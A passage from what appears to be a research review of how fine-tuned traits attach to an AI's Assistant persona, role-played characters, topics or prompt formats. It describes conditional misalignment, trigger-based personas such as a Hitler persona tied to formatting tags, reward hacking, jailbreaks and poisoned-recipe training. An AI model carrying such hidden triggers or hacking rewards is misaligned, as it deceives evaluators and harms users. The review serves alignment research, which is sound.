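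### Whose statements a model favours

Role tags can also affect behaviour in a simpler way, by changing how much weight the model gives to a statement. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, wrote short conversations in which the user and the Assistant contradict each other. The user might say that a chair is green and the Assistant that it is yellow, and then the user asks what colour the chair is. Other conversations give conflicting numbers for a letter such as $x$. Neither speaker has any better evidence, and each speaks last equally often. The researchers scored 52 models by how many answers matched each speaker:

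$$\text{bias} = \frac{N_{\text{user}} - N_{\text{assistant}}}{N_{\text{user}} + N_{\text{assistant}}}$$

A score of +1 means that the model always sides with the user, and −1 that it always sides with the Assistant. These scores come from the answer rates in the paper:

| Model | Numbers | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.70 | +0.86 |
| GPT-5 | −0.12 | +0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.12 | +0.07 |
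| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +0.53 | +0.95 |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | +0.08 | +0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, base | +0.17 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | +0.32 | +0.50 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that base models and reasoning models are close to neutral, while most instruction-tuned models favour the user. The Llama models fit this description well. But Qwen's larger base model already leans towards the user, and GPT-5 strongly favours the user on colours, though it is nearly neutral on numbers.

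The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on several public datasets to find out which kind of training creates the bias. Training on human preferences between replies increased the bias towards the user, and training on worked reasoning reduced it. Reasoning seems to help because the model then ignores who spoke. In 100 samples from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, 88 treated the most recent statement as the current one, regardless of who made it.

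The researchers could also shift the bias in either direction with a few hundred steps of direct preference optimization, using the user's answer as the preferred one in some runs and the Assistant's in others. The models lost almost none of their ability in mathematics or general knowledge.

This bias may depend on who the model takes to be speaking rather than on the tag. The balanced design rules out differences in content and order, but the tag is also the model's only clue to who made each statement. A character that trusts its user would give the same answers as a network that gives more weight to text after a certain tag. A better way to tell the two apart would be to give the speakers ordinary names and explain in the prompt which of them is the assistant.

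The learned goal is much less likely to be attached to a topic. Models trained only on conflicting numbers also changed their answers about colours, and vice versa. The change carried over to long debates about philosophy and public policy. For example, a model trained to side with the user about the colour of a chair became more likely to side with the user about whether to expand the US Supreme Court.

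## What remains of the Assistant when the model plays another character

Whether the model keeps a goal attached to the Assistant persona while playing another character depends on how much of that persona remains.

### An axis with the Assistant at one end

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five different system prompts, which makes 1,200 answers per role, and gave another 1,200 answers as itself. A judge model threw out the answers that didn't express the role. The researchers then averaged the model's activity over the words of the remaining answers and took a difference of means:

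$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r$$

Here $\bar{h}_r$ is the average activity in role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles that the model fully adopted. The further a reply's activity lies along $v$, the more it resembles the default Assistant's.

This calculation would produce some direction even if the Assistant were an ordinary role. So the researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differ most, without using the default Assistant's answers. This direction was similar to $v$, with evaluators and consultants towards one end and characters such as bards and ghosts towards the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end.

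Every answer came after the same role tag, so the axis can't simply represent the chat format. It could still partly represent a plain, explanatory style, because consultants write more like ChatGPT than bards do. GPT-4o's assistant persona feature is harder to interpret because it activates most strongly on that tag.

Steering along the axis also changes what base models write. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the base versions as these models completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end led to completions about more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious calling. Post-training therefore seems to build the Assistant partly from helpful human characters that the model learned in pretraining.

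The Assistant often remains visible in ordinary role-play. When the system prompt made Qwen an economist and the user asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it answered that it came from São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

### Drifting away from the Assistant

A model can also move along the axis without anyone steering it or asking for role-play. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing tasks but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

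The models' position on the axis seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said, rather than on the gradual loss of character that "drift" suggests. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. Users in emotional conversations keep saying things that call for a different sort of speaker.

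A model also tends to give harmful answers more often when it is further from the Assistant. The researchers used 2,750 opening turns to put a model in various roles, then followed each with harmful questions. The distance of the first reply from the Assistant correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. The role matters too, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon is more harmful.

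To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activity at one layer and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is its position along the axis, assuming $v$ has length 1. If the minimum $\tau$ is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3 units of $v$. If the position is 7, it changes nothing. The researchers set $\tau$ near the Assistant's average and applied the formula at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

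The researchers tested the cap on jailbreaks that give the model a harmful persona. Without the cap, the three models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time when jailbroken, and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked the same kinds of question without a jailbreak. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. In one long conversation without the cap, Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same messages with the cap, Llama recognised the user's distress.

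With the cap, Qwen still played a broker who sells insider information, but it suggested legal alternatives or refused the user's requests, so a reply can evidently express the Assistant's values under another character's name.

The Assistant can also return by itself. In the uncapped version of that conversation, the user asked for several ordinary explanations, and Qwen moved back into the Assistant's range. It then refused to help with a fake passport about half the time, though it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that over long conversations, assigned characters similarly become less distinctive and the models' safety behaviour moves back towards its usual level. One explanation it offers is that a growing conversation dilutes the description of the character.

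### A janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog

The axis reduces the Assistant to a single number. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for the Assistant's parts in two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the first setting, the model replied to emotional messages as the default Assistant. In the second, it replied as Jamy the janitor, Jane the English teacher, a factory robot or Poppy the dog. In the third, a user asked it for a story whose character felt one of the same emotions.

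The researchers measured features around the start of the reply and on the words "you" and "I". They kept the features that were common and distinguished the settings, then steered the model with each one. In Gemma, 11 features gave other characters a trait of the Assistant or part of its identity. Turning up one of them made a persona repeatedly ask whether it could help, and another made it describe itself as an AI. The table shows how often such features were active, averaged over the features.

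| Model | Default Assistant | Role-play | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 83% of samples | 51% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 56% | 0.03% |

The averages combine features that differ greatly. A feature for comforting the user was active in at least 99.5% of samples for all five of Gemma's speakers. A feature for being Gemma, Google's language model, was active in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the persona.

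Some of the gap between role-play and stories may come from the difference in tasks. A model playing a kind teacher would comfort an upset user even if none of the Assistant remained, and the stories had no upset user. A story in which an AI assistant consoles somebody would be a fairer comparison.

The stories help separate the persona from the format. The user asked for them in a chat, so each story followed the same tag as any other reply. The Assistant features were almost never active in the stories, so they must depend on more than the tag. But the researchers had discarded features that were about equally active in every setting, which would include any feature for the chat format. The model may have such features, and a goal attached to one of them would be as active in stories as anywhere else.

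### Features for immersive role-play

Danilov and colleagues also found features that are active when the model is immersed in a character, a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode. The two clearest features in Gemma were active in every requested story, but in only 4% and 8% of the default Assistant's samples. One was active in at least 91% of samples for each persona. The other was active in at least 97% for the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 45% for Jane, whose style is closest to the Assistant's. A similar feature in Llama was active in essentially all the role-play and requested stories and never in the default Assistant's replies.

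Turning these features up makes the writing more literary and the characters more vivid, while turning them down brings back the Assistant's way of speaking, so the model sounds like an assistant trying to play a part. For example, an elven archivist had been adjusting her silver spectacles and smoothing her velvet robe, but with the features turned down she cheerfully gave her name and said it was an honour to have the user there.

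As a check, the researchers steered Gemma with 50 random directions at each of the three layers they studied. Many of these directions changed the text in some consistent way, but none brought out the Assistant.

A role-played character thus has both the immersion features and a good part of the Assistant's features, while a character in a story has only the immersion features. Immersion can also begin without a request for role-play. When users expressed stress, one of Gemma's immersion features was active in 23% of the default Assistant's replies. Llama needed several turns, and in a pilot with 12 opening prompts, its immersion reached the level seen in role-play by the fourth turn. One conversation began with a user who felt helpless about tiling a kitchen, and by the tenth turn Llama was describing holding the user close and guiding their hand to the putty knife. Danilov and colleagues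 think the immersion features may help move a model along the Assistant Axis.

These results suggest that a goal attached to the Assistant should partly persist in role-play but rarely appear in stories. The chocolate model should still add some chocolate to its recipes when it plays a factory robot, but its novels should contain little more chocolate than other novels. A goal attached to the chat format should appear in both role-play and stories, provided that the user asks for the story in a chat. Stories requested in a chat should therefore distinguish the two kinds of goal better than role-play would. This remains a prediction, because neither Lu and colleagues nor Danilov and colleagues tested a model with a planted goal.

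### A habit rewarded in one personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trait that spread from one character to ChatGPT's default personality. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained by rewarding a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward turned out to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

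OpenAI gave these rewards only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as goblins appeared more often in answers with the prompt during training, they also increased by nearly the same factor in answers without it. With invented numbers, if they rose from 1% to 10% of Nerdy answers, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.1% of ordinary ones.

The two rates grew in equal proportion, as they would if training had raised the score of "goblin" by the same amount for every character. A language model gives each possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities, so adding a fixed amount $b$ to the score of a rare word multiplies its probability by about $e^b$. In that case, most of the difference between Nerdy and ordinary answers could come from the prompt, which asks for playful language, and the trained change would hardly depend on the character.

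The habit of mentioning goblins may also have spread through the training data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples in later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. If the examples had ordinary prompts, they directly taught the default Assistant to mention goblins.

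### Training one character and testing another

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version. They fine-tuned each model to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested it under many others, including prompts to play an angel, an amnesiac and a world-weary detective. They did the same for flattery, short reasoning and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They used 15 training prompts, four behaviours and two models (Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B), which gave 120 fine-tuned models.

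| Behaviour | Training prompt | Rate under that prompt | Rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | "You are a helpful assistant." | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Goblins | Average of three other prompts | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Reward hacking | "You are a helpful assistant." | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Reward hacking | Average of three other prompts | 78.0% | 27.0% |

The helpful-assistant figures are for Qwen. As predicted, a habit trained into the Assistant largely persisted when the model played other characters, although some of the other prompts, such as having no system prompt, were already close to the Assistant. When the goblin habit was trained under the other prompts, it stayed almost entirely within them. Reward hacking spread much more, so how far a habit spreads depends on the behaviour as well as the character.

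The researchers could partly predict the spread before any fine-tuning. For each system prompt, they averaged the model's activity just before its reply over 10,000 web texts, and compared this average $\mu_s$ with the average without a system prompt, $\mu_0$:

$$d(s) = 1 - \cos(\mu_s, \mu_0)$$

Zhao and colleagues averaged each prompt's distance from the default over several middle layers. The further a prompt was from the default, the more the trained behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. They propose that all characters share a default persona, so a change to that persona affects every character, while a change to a distant character stays local.

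One of their interventions supports this. While training Qwen to mention goblins under a helpful-assistant prompt, they added a penalty for any change in its replies when there was no system prompt. The rate of goblin mentions fell from 39.4% to 4.5% under other prompts but was still 61.0% under the training prompt. The penalty never used the detective or the angel, but goblin mentions fell for the other characters too, as expected if they share something with the default.

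However, the shared part could be the chat format. Zhao and colleagues restored the original activity at one layer of the fine-tuned models, either on the system prompt or on the Assistant's tag. Behaviours that had stayed with one character depended more on the system prompt, while those that had spread to other characters depended more on the tag. Restoring the tag's activity at layer 16 cut reward hacking from 72% to 46% in the model trained as a helpful assistant. The researchers think the tag may carry the influence of the default persona. But a behaviour attached to the chat format would also depend on the tag and appear under every system prompt. Zhao and colleagues didn't test requested stories, which might have separated the two explanations.

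The prompt's wording may also act as a cue. Zhao and colleagues trained one character, a playful mentor, to answer web texts exactly as the default Assistant would, which reduced its distance from the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then trained the usual behaviours under that prompt. Reward hacking now spread completely, as the theory predicts. But the gap in how often the model mentioned goblins under the mentor prompt and under other prompts only narrowed from 62 percentage points to 51, so goblin mentions still depended on something about the prompt.

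Yet fine-tuned behaviour seems to stay more confined to its training prompt when that prompt describes a character than when it is an arbitrary cue. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice with various system prompts, then asked it general questions. When the training prompt was a session number, the model gave misaligned answers 57% of the time with that prompt and 49% of the time with other prompts. When the training prompt cast the model as a homunculus, an artificial being from alchemy, the rates were 67% and 28%.

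Training on examples both with and without a trait can confine it much more tightly. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on 500 evil replies to prompts that began with a trigger and 500 harmless replies to the same prompts without it. The evil character then appeared with the trigger and stayed near its normal level without it. They did the same with flattering and fact-inventing characters. Some triggers named the character and others were unrelated words such as "SUDO", so a model can learn when to switch characters whether or not the trigger names the character.

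The mentor's prompt was the first line of ChatGPT's Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins hardly spread beyond it in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, unlike in ChatGPT. The difference could come from the reuse of data or from reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could also come from ChatGPT having had far more training as the default Assistant than their small models. When they first trained a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, flattery that they later trained under other prompts spread more widely, and the gap in flattery between the training prompt and the rest fell from 20.7 points to 7.4.

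### From human characters to the Assistant

The Assistant can also pick up traits from characters it never played. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser starts to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary chats where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite.

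The researchers then trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories with two kinds of adviser. When someone said "don't", helpful advisers started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. Other runs swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The Assistant showed the helpful adviser's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive adviser's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, it showed the dismissive adviser's quirk more often than the helpful one's.

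This is better evidence that learned goals attach to a character than the spread of goblins is. Both kinds of story appeared after the same tag in the chat format, so the format can't explain why the Assistant resembled one adviser more than the other, or why the preference reversed when only the system prompt changed.

The advisers did differ in tone, which might matter more than who they were. A tighter comparison, run on GPT-4.1, used the same stories for both groups and changed only the name of the university on objects such as the adviser's cup. The Assistant adopted the quirks of advisers from elite universities 49.6% of the time and those of other advisers 21.7% of the time. The model apparently represents the Assistant as more like a Harvard graduate, even though nobody trained it to think of itself as one.

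*Story Imprinting* argues that such results complicate the persona selection model, because a story about a human is not direct evidence about the Assistant. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs didn't influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans did. The quirk may belong to helpful, polite speakers in general, and the Assistant may have it because it is one of them.

This also qualifies the prediction that the Assistant's goals should rarely appear in stories. Danilov and colleagues asked for stories about emotional characters, who had no reason to behave like an assistant. A goal trained into the Assistant might well appear in a story about a patient, knowledgeable adviser, even if it never appears in one about a pirate.

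## When training ties a behaviour to a topic or a format

Fine-tuning on bad behaviour can make a model broadly misaligned, but only when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) call this effect conditional misalignment in their paper *Conditional misalignment*. One of the models they trained gives harmless answers to ordinary questions but harmful answers when the question mentions fishing. If the training had simply given the Assistant a bad character, that character should have appeared whatever the user asked about.

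### Poisoned fish

The researchers generated recipes for 3,000 dishes with fish or seafood and 3,000 without. Every fish recipe included something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and the other recipes were all safe. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of these recipes in which 10%, 20% or 30% were poisonous.

They then asked the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea. These are the results they single out for GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes:

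| Question | Ordinary version | Sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Bored on a road trip / on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Making a quick buck / in the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party / a seafood dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |

With 100 sampled answers per question, the lowest of these rates amounts to only one or two answers. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, would not have revealed the problem either. The model did as well on it as the original GPT-4o, whereas models with ordinary emergent misalignment do worse.

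A question about a seafood dinner party gives the model an obvious chance to suggest poison, but doing so would just repeat the trained habit. Advice on making money at sea has nothing to do with recipes, so harmful answers there are better evidence that training tied something broader than a cooking habit to fish. A useful control would be a model trained on the same number of poisonous recipes spread over all kinds of dishes. If it did equally badly on both versions of each question, the contrast between fish and other food in training would explain the original model's difference between the two versions.

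Some misalignment appears even without the fish cue. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions in any mixture, but its appendix shows some from GPT-4.1 even when poisonous recipes made up 10% of the mixture, and more at 30%. GPT-4o gave fewer such answers.

### Insecure code in a Python template

In the second experiment, the good and bad data looked completely different. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code from the original work on emergent misalignment with ordinary chats in which GPT-4.1 wrote the replies. They asked the model the eight questions with no system prompt, and again with a system prompt that told it to put its answer inside a Python string.

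| Model | No system prompt, up to 90% insecure code | Python template, 20% insecure code | Python template, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained under the template even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gives misaligned answers about 20% of the time to the plain questions and 65% of the time when the prompt evokes coding. Adding one ordinary conversation for every nine pieces of insecure code therefore removed nearly all the misalignment that a standard test would find, but a good deal remained under the template.

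Wang and colleagues' mixtures of secure and insecure code did cause misalignment on general questions once enough of the code was insecure. But the network could not easily use the prompts in those mixtures to distinguish the good examples from the bad. Although the comparison is rough because the two teams used different test questions, it suggests that what the good data looks like matters as well as how much of it there is.

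When a user offers to grant the model one wish, misalignment under the template peaks at an intermediate share of insecure code and then falls, which the averages don't show. The researchers trained six copies of the model at several of the shares to check that this wasn't noise. The main result also held for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. When they trained that model on bad security advice instead of code, asking it to explain things as if to a complete beginner was enough to bring out the misalignment.

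### Good data added afterwards

A developer who discovers emergent misalignment might try to repair the model with more training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python template, the rate was about ten times higher but still only 0.41%, or roughly ten answers out of 2,400, concentrated on two of the eight questions.

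The result held with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a different source of ordinary conversations. Still, it is much weaker evidence than the mixing experiment. Later training removed nearly all of the behaviour, including most of what the template could bring out.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a more worrying case in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on tests where the model acted as an agent. The remaining misalignment appeared in a different format from the safety training, much as with the ordinary chat and the Python template.

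### Why contrast teaches a condition

In the Bayesian account of fine-tuning, ordinary conversations are evidence for a character who is malicious only when coding. Dubiński and colleagues offer a more mechanical explanation. Training can lower the loss by changing either the model's general tendencies or tendencies that depend on features of the prompt, such as a code template. Their remedies mostly reverse the general change.

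A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose the chance of misaligned behaviour is

$$P = \sigma(u + c\,k)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $u$ is the general tendency, $c$ is the extra tendency tied to a cue, and $k$ is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't. All the insecure code has $k = 1$, so each training step on it raises $u$ and $c$ equally. Ordinary chat has $k = 0$, so training on it can lower $u$ but can't touch $c$. With invented numbers, suppose that $u$ starts at −6 and that training on code continues until misbehaviour on code reaches 50%:

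| Training | $u$ | $c$ | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Code only | −3 | 3 | 4.7% | 50% |
| Code mixed with chat | −6 | 6 | 0.25% | 50% |
| Code, then chat | −6 | 3 | 0.25% | 4.7% |

When chat and code are mixed, the chat keeps lowering $u$ while the code still trains bad behaviour, so $c$ alone has to produce it. When the chat comes afterwards, nothing raises $c$ any further, and the fall in $u$ also lowers the rate with the cue. The researchers found this order in the rates with the cue: 65% after code alone, 25% after mixing, and 0.41% after later training on chat.

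The model also predicts some dependence on the cue when there is no contrast, as in the second row. This fits the result for GPT-4o trained on code alone, which was about three times as misaligned when prompts evoked coding.

### A narrow cue and a broad behaviour

Models trained to write insecure code in Python templates also give harmful advice and endorse extreme views on subjects that have nothing to do with code. If they had learned only to write insecure code in that format, they would answer a question about gender roles normally and put the answer in a string. The template is a narrow cue, but it triggers the same broad misalignment as in models trained only on bad data. Dubiński and colleagues therefore suggest that models learn "conditional personas", and can have a completely different character depending on a seemingly insignificant detail of the prompt.

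The clearest example is a persona tied to formatting tags, from Betley and colleagues' *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Each question also told the model to put its answer between a start tag and an end tag. The training data included another 3,000 ordinary instructions and maths problems without this request. After training, the model still normally identified itself as ChatGPT. With the tags, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

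Less than 3% of the examples had the tags, and a favourite composer isn't harmful in itself, so the model must have combined the answers into a character and then tied that character to the format. A change of name is better evidence of a change of character than the results of the fish and Python experiments, which would look the same if the model had a single Assistant character that behaved badly on topics related to the sea.

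The researchers measured only what the models wrote, but one could also look for the same change inside the fish model. If a second character takes over, GPT-4o's toxic persona feature should be more active on the fishing trip question than on the road trip question, and its assistant persona feature should be less active. If the Assistant has only learned an exception for fish, the assistant feature might hardly change.

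They also didn't change the speaker. A useful test would be whether the fish model also gives harmful answers when it plays a janitor or continues a plain-text story set on a trawler. If it does, the behaviour may be tied to fish in the network as a whole.

A conditional persona complicates the four tests for what a goal is attached to. Suppose the chocolate model has a persona that loves chocolate but appears only inside formatting tags. None of the tests would detect the goal if the prompts lacked those tags. When the tags are present, the praise would survive a change of topic and fade with a change of speaker, as it would if the goal were attached to an ordinary persona. The tests therefore have to start from a prompt that brings out the behaviour, which an auditor may not have.

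### Topic cues and format cues

Fish is a topic, and formatting tags are a format. The Python template is harder to classify because it contains the word "code" as well as a layout. Dubiński and colleagues partly separated topic from layout by testing other prompts. Adding a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, which mentions the topic but contains no code, raised misalignment moderately. Templates that looked like code tended to raise it more, so both topic and layout seem to contribute.

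"Format" here means the layout or wording of a message inside the conversation. The chat template was the same with and without the cue, so it can't explain the difference in behaviour. The behaviour could still require the template as well as the cue, since the researchers didn't test plain text.

Training can also tie a behaviour to a meaningless cue. In a small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, a researcher fine-tuned a Qwen model on bad medical advice, with a short label as the system prompt. One label identified the query as medical, and the other was "FLAMINGO BURRITO". With either label, misalignment on non-medical questions stayed close to the original model's level when the label was absent during the test. When the researcher put the label back, the model was as misaligned on those questions as one trained without any label.

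On medical questions, these models gave bad advice with or without the label. They seem to have learned that either the topic or the label is enough to trigger it. The simple formula above doesn't explain this well, because it predicts that one cue alone should produce less bad advice than both together. The experiment used one model per label and a single random seed, so the pattern needs to be replicated before it counts as strong evidence.

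Another forum study from 2026 found a cue by accident. To make a well-behaved control, its author fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 of Dubiński and colleagues' ordinary conversations. Qwen's chat software silently added its default system prompt to every example. That prompt says that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time with the sentence about Qwen and 2.1% without it. The original model gave none in either case. Two more training runs showed similar gaps.

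The sentence about Qwen states who the model is, so it might work through a persona. It might equally work as a marker of the training data, like the flamingo label. The author proposed testing "You are Llama" and a nonsense sentence of the same length, but didn't do so.

The sentence also made more of the fine-tuned model's answers incoherent, and the main figures leave those answers out. Counting every answer shrinks the gap to 3.5% against 1.9%. Almost all of the gap came from 18 questions the author wrote, and practically none came from the standard eight. It is also unclear why ordinary conversations caused any misalignment, although some contain older replies of doubtful quality.

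Similar accidents seem to happen in commercial models. In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), Murray, Qi and colleagues argue that developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each with its own phrasing and layout, and that models learn to use the phrasing and layout as cues for how to respond. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. GPT-5.1 wrote a Python program in response to a few everyday conditionals, such as going for a walk if it's sunny.

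To find such cases, the researchers built an automatic search that tries combinations of prompt features and concentrates on those that produce inappropriate replies. They reworded the most effective prompts 20 times each and sampled 100 replies to each rewording. The failures usually recurred in tens of percent of the samples, so most didn't depend on one exact wording. But the search looks for the worst cases, so its results don't show how often users encounter them.

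Murray and colleagues could trace the causes in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, where they often found a simple correlation that nobody had noticed. The cues in the commercial models are still a guess. These failures show that ordinary post-training can tie a behaviour to a superficial cue, which conditional misalignment would require in practice. They aren't examples of emergent misalignment either.

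### Inoculation prompts as triggers

Besides asking for the bad behaviour, an inoculation prompt gives every bad example a distinctive cue, and the cue can become a condition.

Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. Earlier work had found that these models behaved well. GPT-4.1 was almost never misaligned on the plain questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class, even though the note said the answer would not intentionally contain errors. The rate for GPT-4o trained on the same requests was 0.3%, and models trained on secure code also stayed near zero.

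They also repeated Tan and colleagues' experiment with insecure code and the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Misalignment then reappeared under prompts that asked for nothing bad, such as one describing a "maximally truth-seeking AI". It was especially common under a prompt that encouraged the model to be politically incorrect. None of these prompts caused misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a model trained on secure code.

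Riché, Tan and colleagues sorted such triggers into types in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026). In three set-ups, the unwanted trait came back under prompts that negated the inoculation prompt (such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant"), copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data.

An instruction not to be evil can make the model evil. Every training example had the same system prompt, so the network couldn't learn from the data which part of it mattered. Any feature that distinguishes this prompt from an ordinary one can serve as a cue, and the negated version shares nearly all its words. The mention of evil might also lead the model to play an evil character, but that wouldn't explain the effect of prompts that only copied the sentence structure, such as one about a "surprising, mysterious assistant".

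The best-known example of a prompt triggering the behaviour it forbids needs careful interpretation. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten models, this largely prevented the persona from appearing without a system prompt. With this inoculation prompt, the models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. So did "When roleplaying, be funny!", though its rate ranged from 0% to 90% between models.

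All these tests kept the request for formatting tags, so the persona depended on two cues. "Be funny" raised the rate from 31% to 69% even in models without inoculation, so inoculation can't fully explain that prompt's effect. The inoculation prompt itself gives clearer evidence of inoculation's effect, because it lowered the rate to zero in models that hadn't trained with it. A different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, produced a much narrower trigger that only close paraphrases of the prompt could match.

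### Whose words the model trains on

Inoculation leaves less behind when the training replies come from the model itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for them. They then measured misalignment on the eight standard questions under the same prompt:

| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
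|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also removed the misalignment under prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning. In the experiment with code for teaching, this training removed the conditional misalignment completely. It hardly helped with Qwen, however, so it isn't a reliable fix.

The researchers also ranked wrong answers from five models by how improbable they were to the model being trained. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek's misalignment was 0.2% with the most probable answers and 8.7% with answers at the fourth of five levels of improbability. This fits the idea that improbable text changes a network more. DeepSeek's rate also fell to 3.1% when the training data included another model's reasoning about why a wrong answer was wanted, and to 6.3% when the researchers removed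 that reasoning but kept the answers that followed it.

These differences matter because companies use inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own replies and usually writes out its reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in that setting. Their tests didn't include the training prompt, so the results can't rule out that the prompt would act as a trigger.

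Some of the benefit of inoculation must come from what the prompt asks for, not only from the condition it creates. The flamingo label, which is meaningless, worked nearly as well as a request for the bad behaviour. But *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that, in models with 6.9 billion parameters, prompts that bring out the trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did. Strong prompts of this kind cut it from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and part of the protection remained when the prompt was present during the test. A prompt that worked only as a trigger would offer no protection in that case.

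### Choosing the condition

If contrast in the training data determines the condition a behaviour is tied to, developers should be able to choose that condition by choosing the contrast. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, using six set-ups in which most training replies combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice. Only 5% of the examples were clean, with just the wanted trait. The researchers repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training data, and gave them many different system prompts, including negations of the inoculation prompt. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

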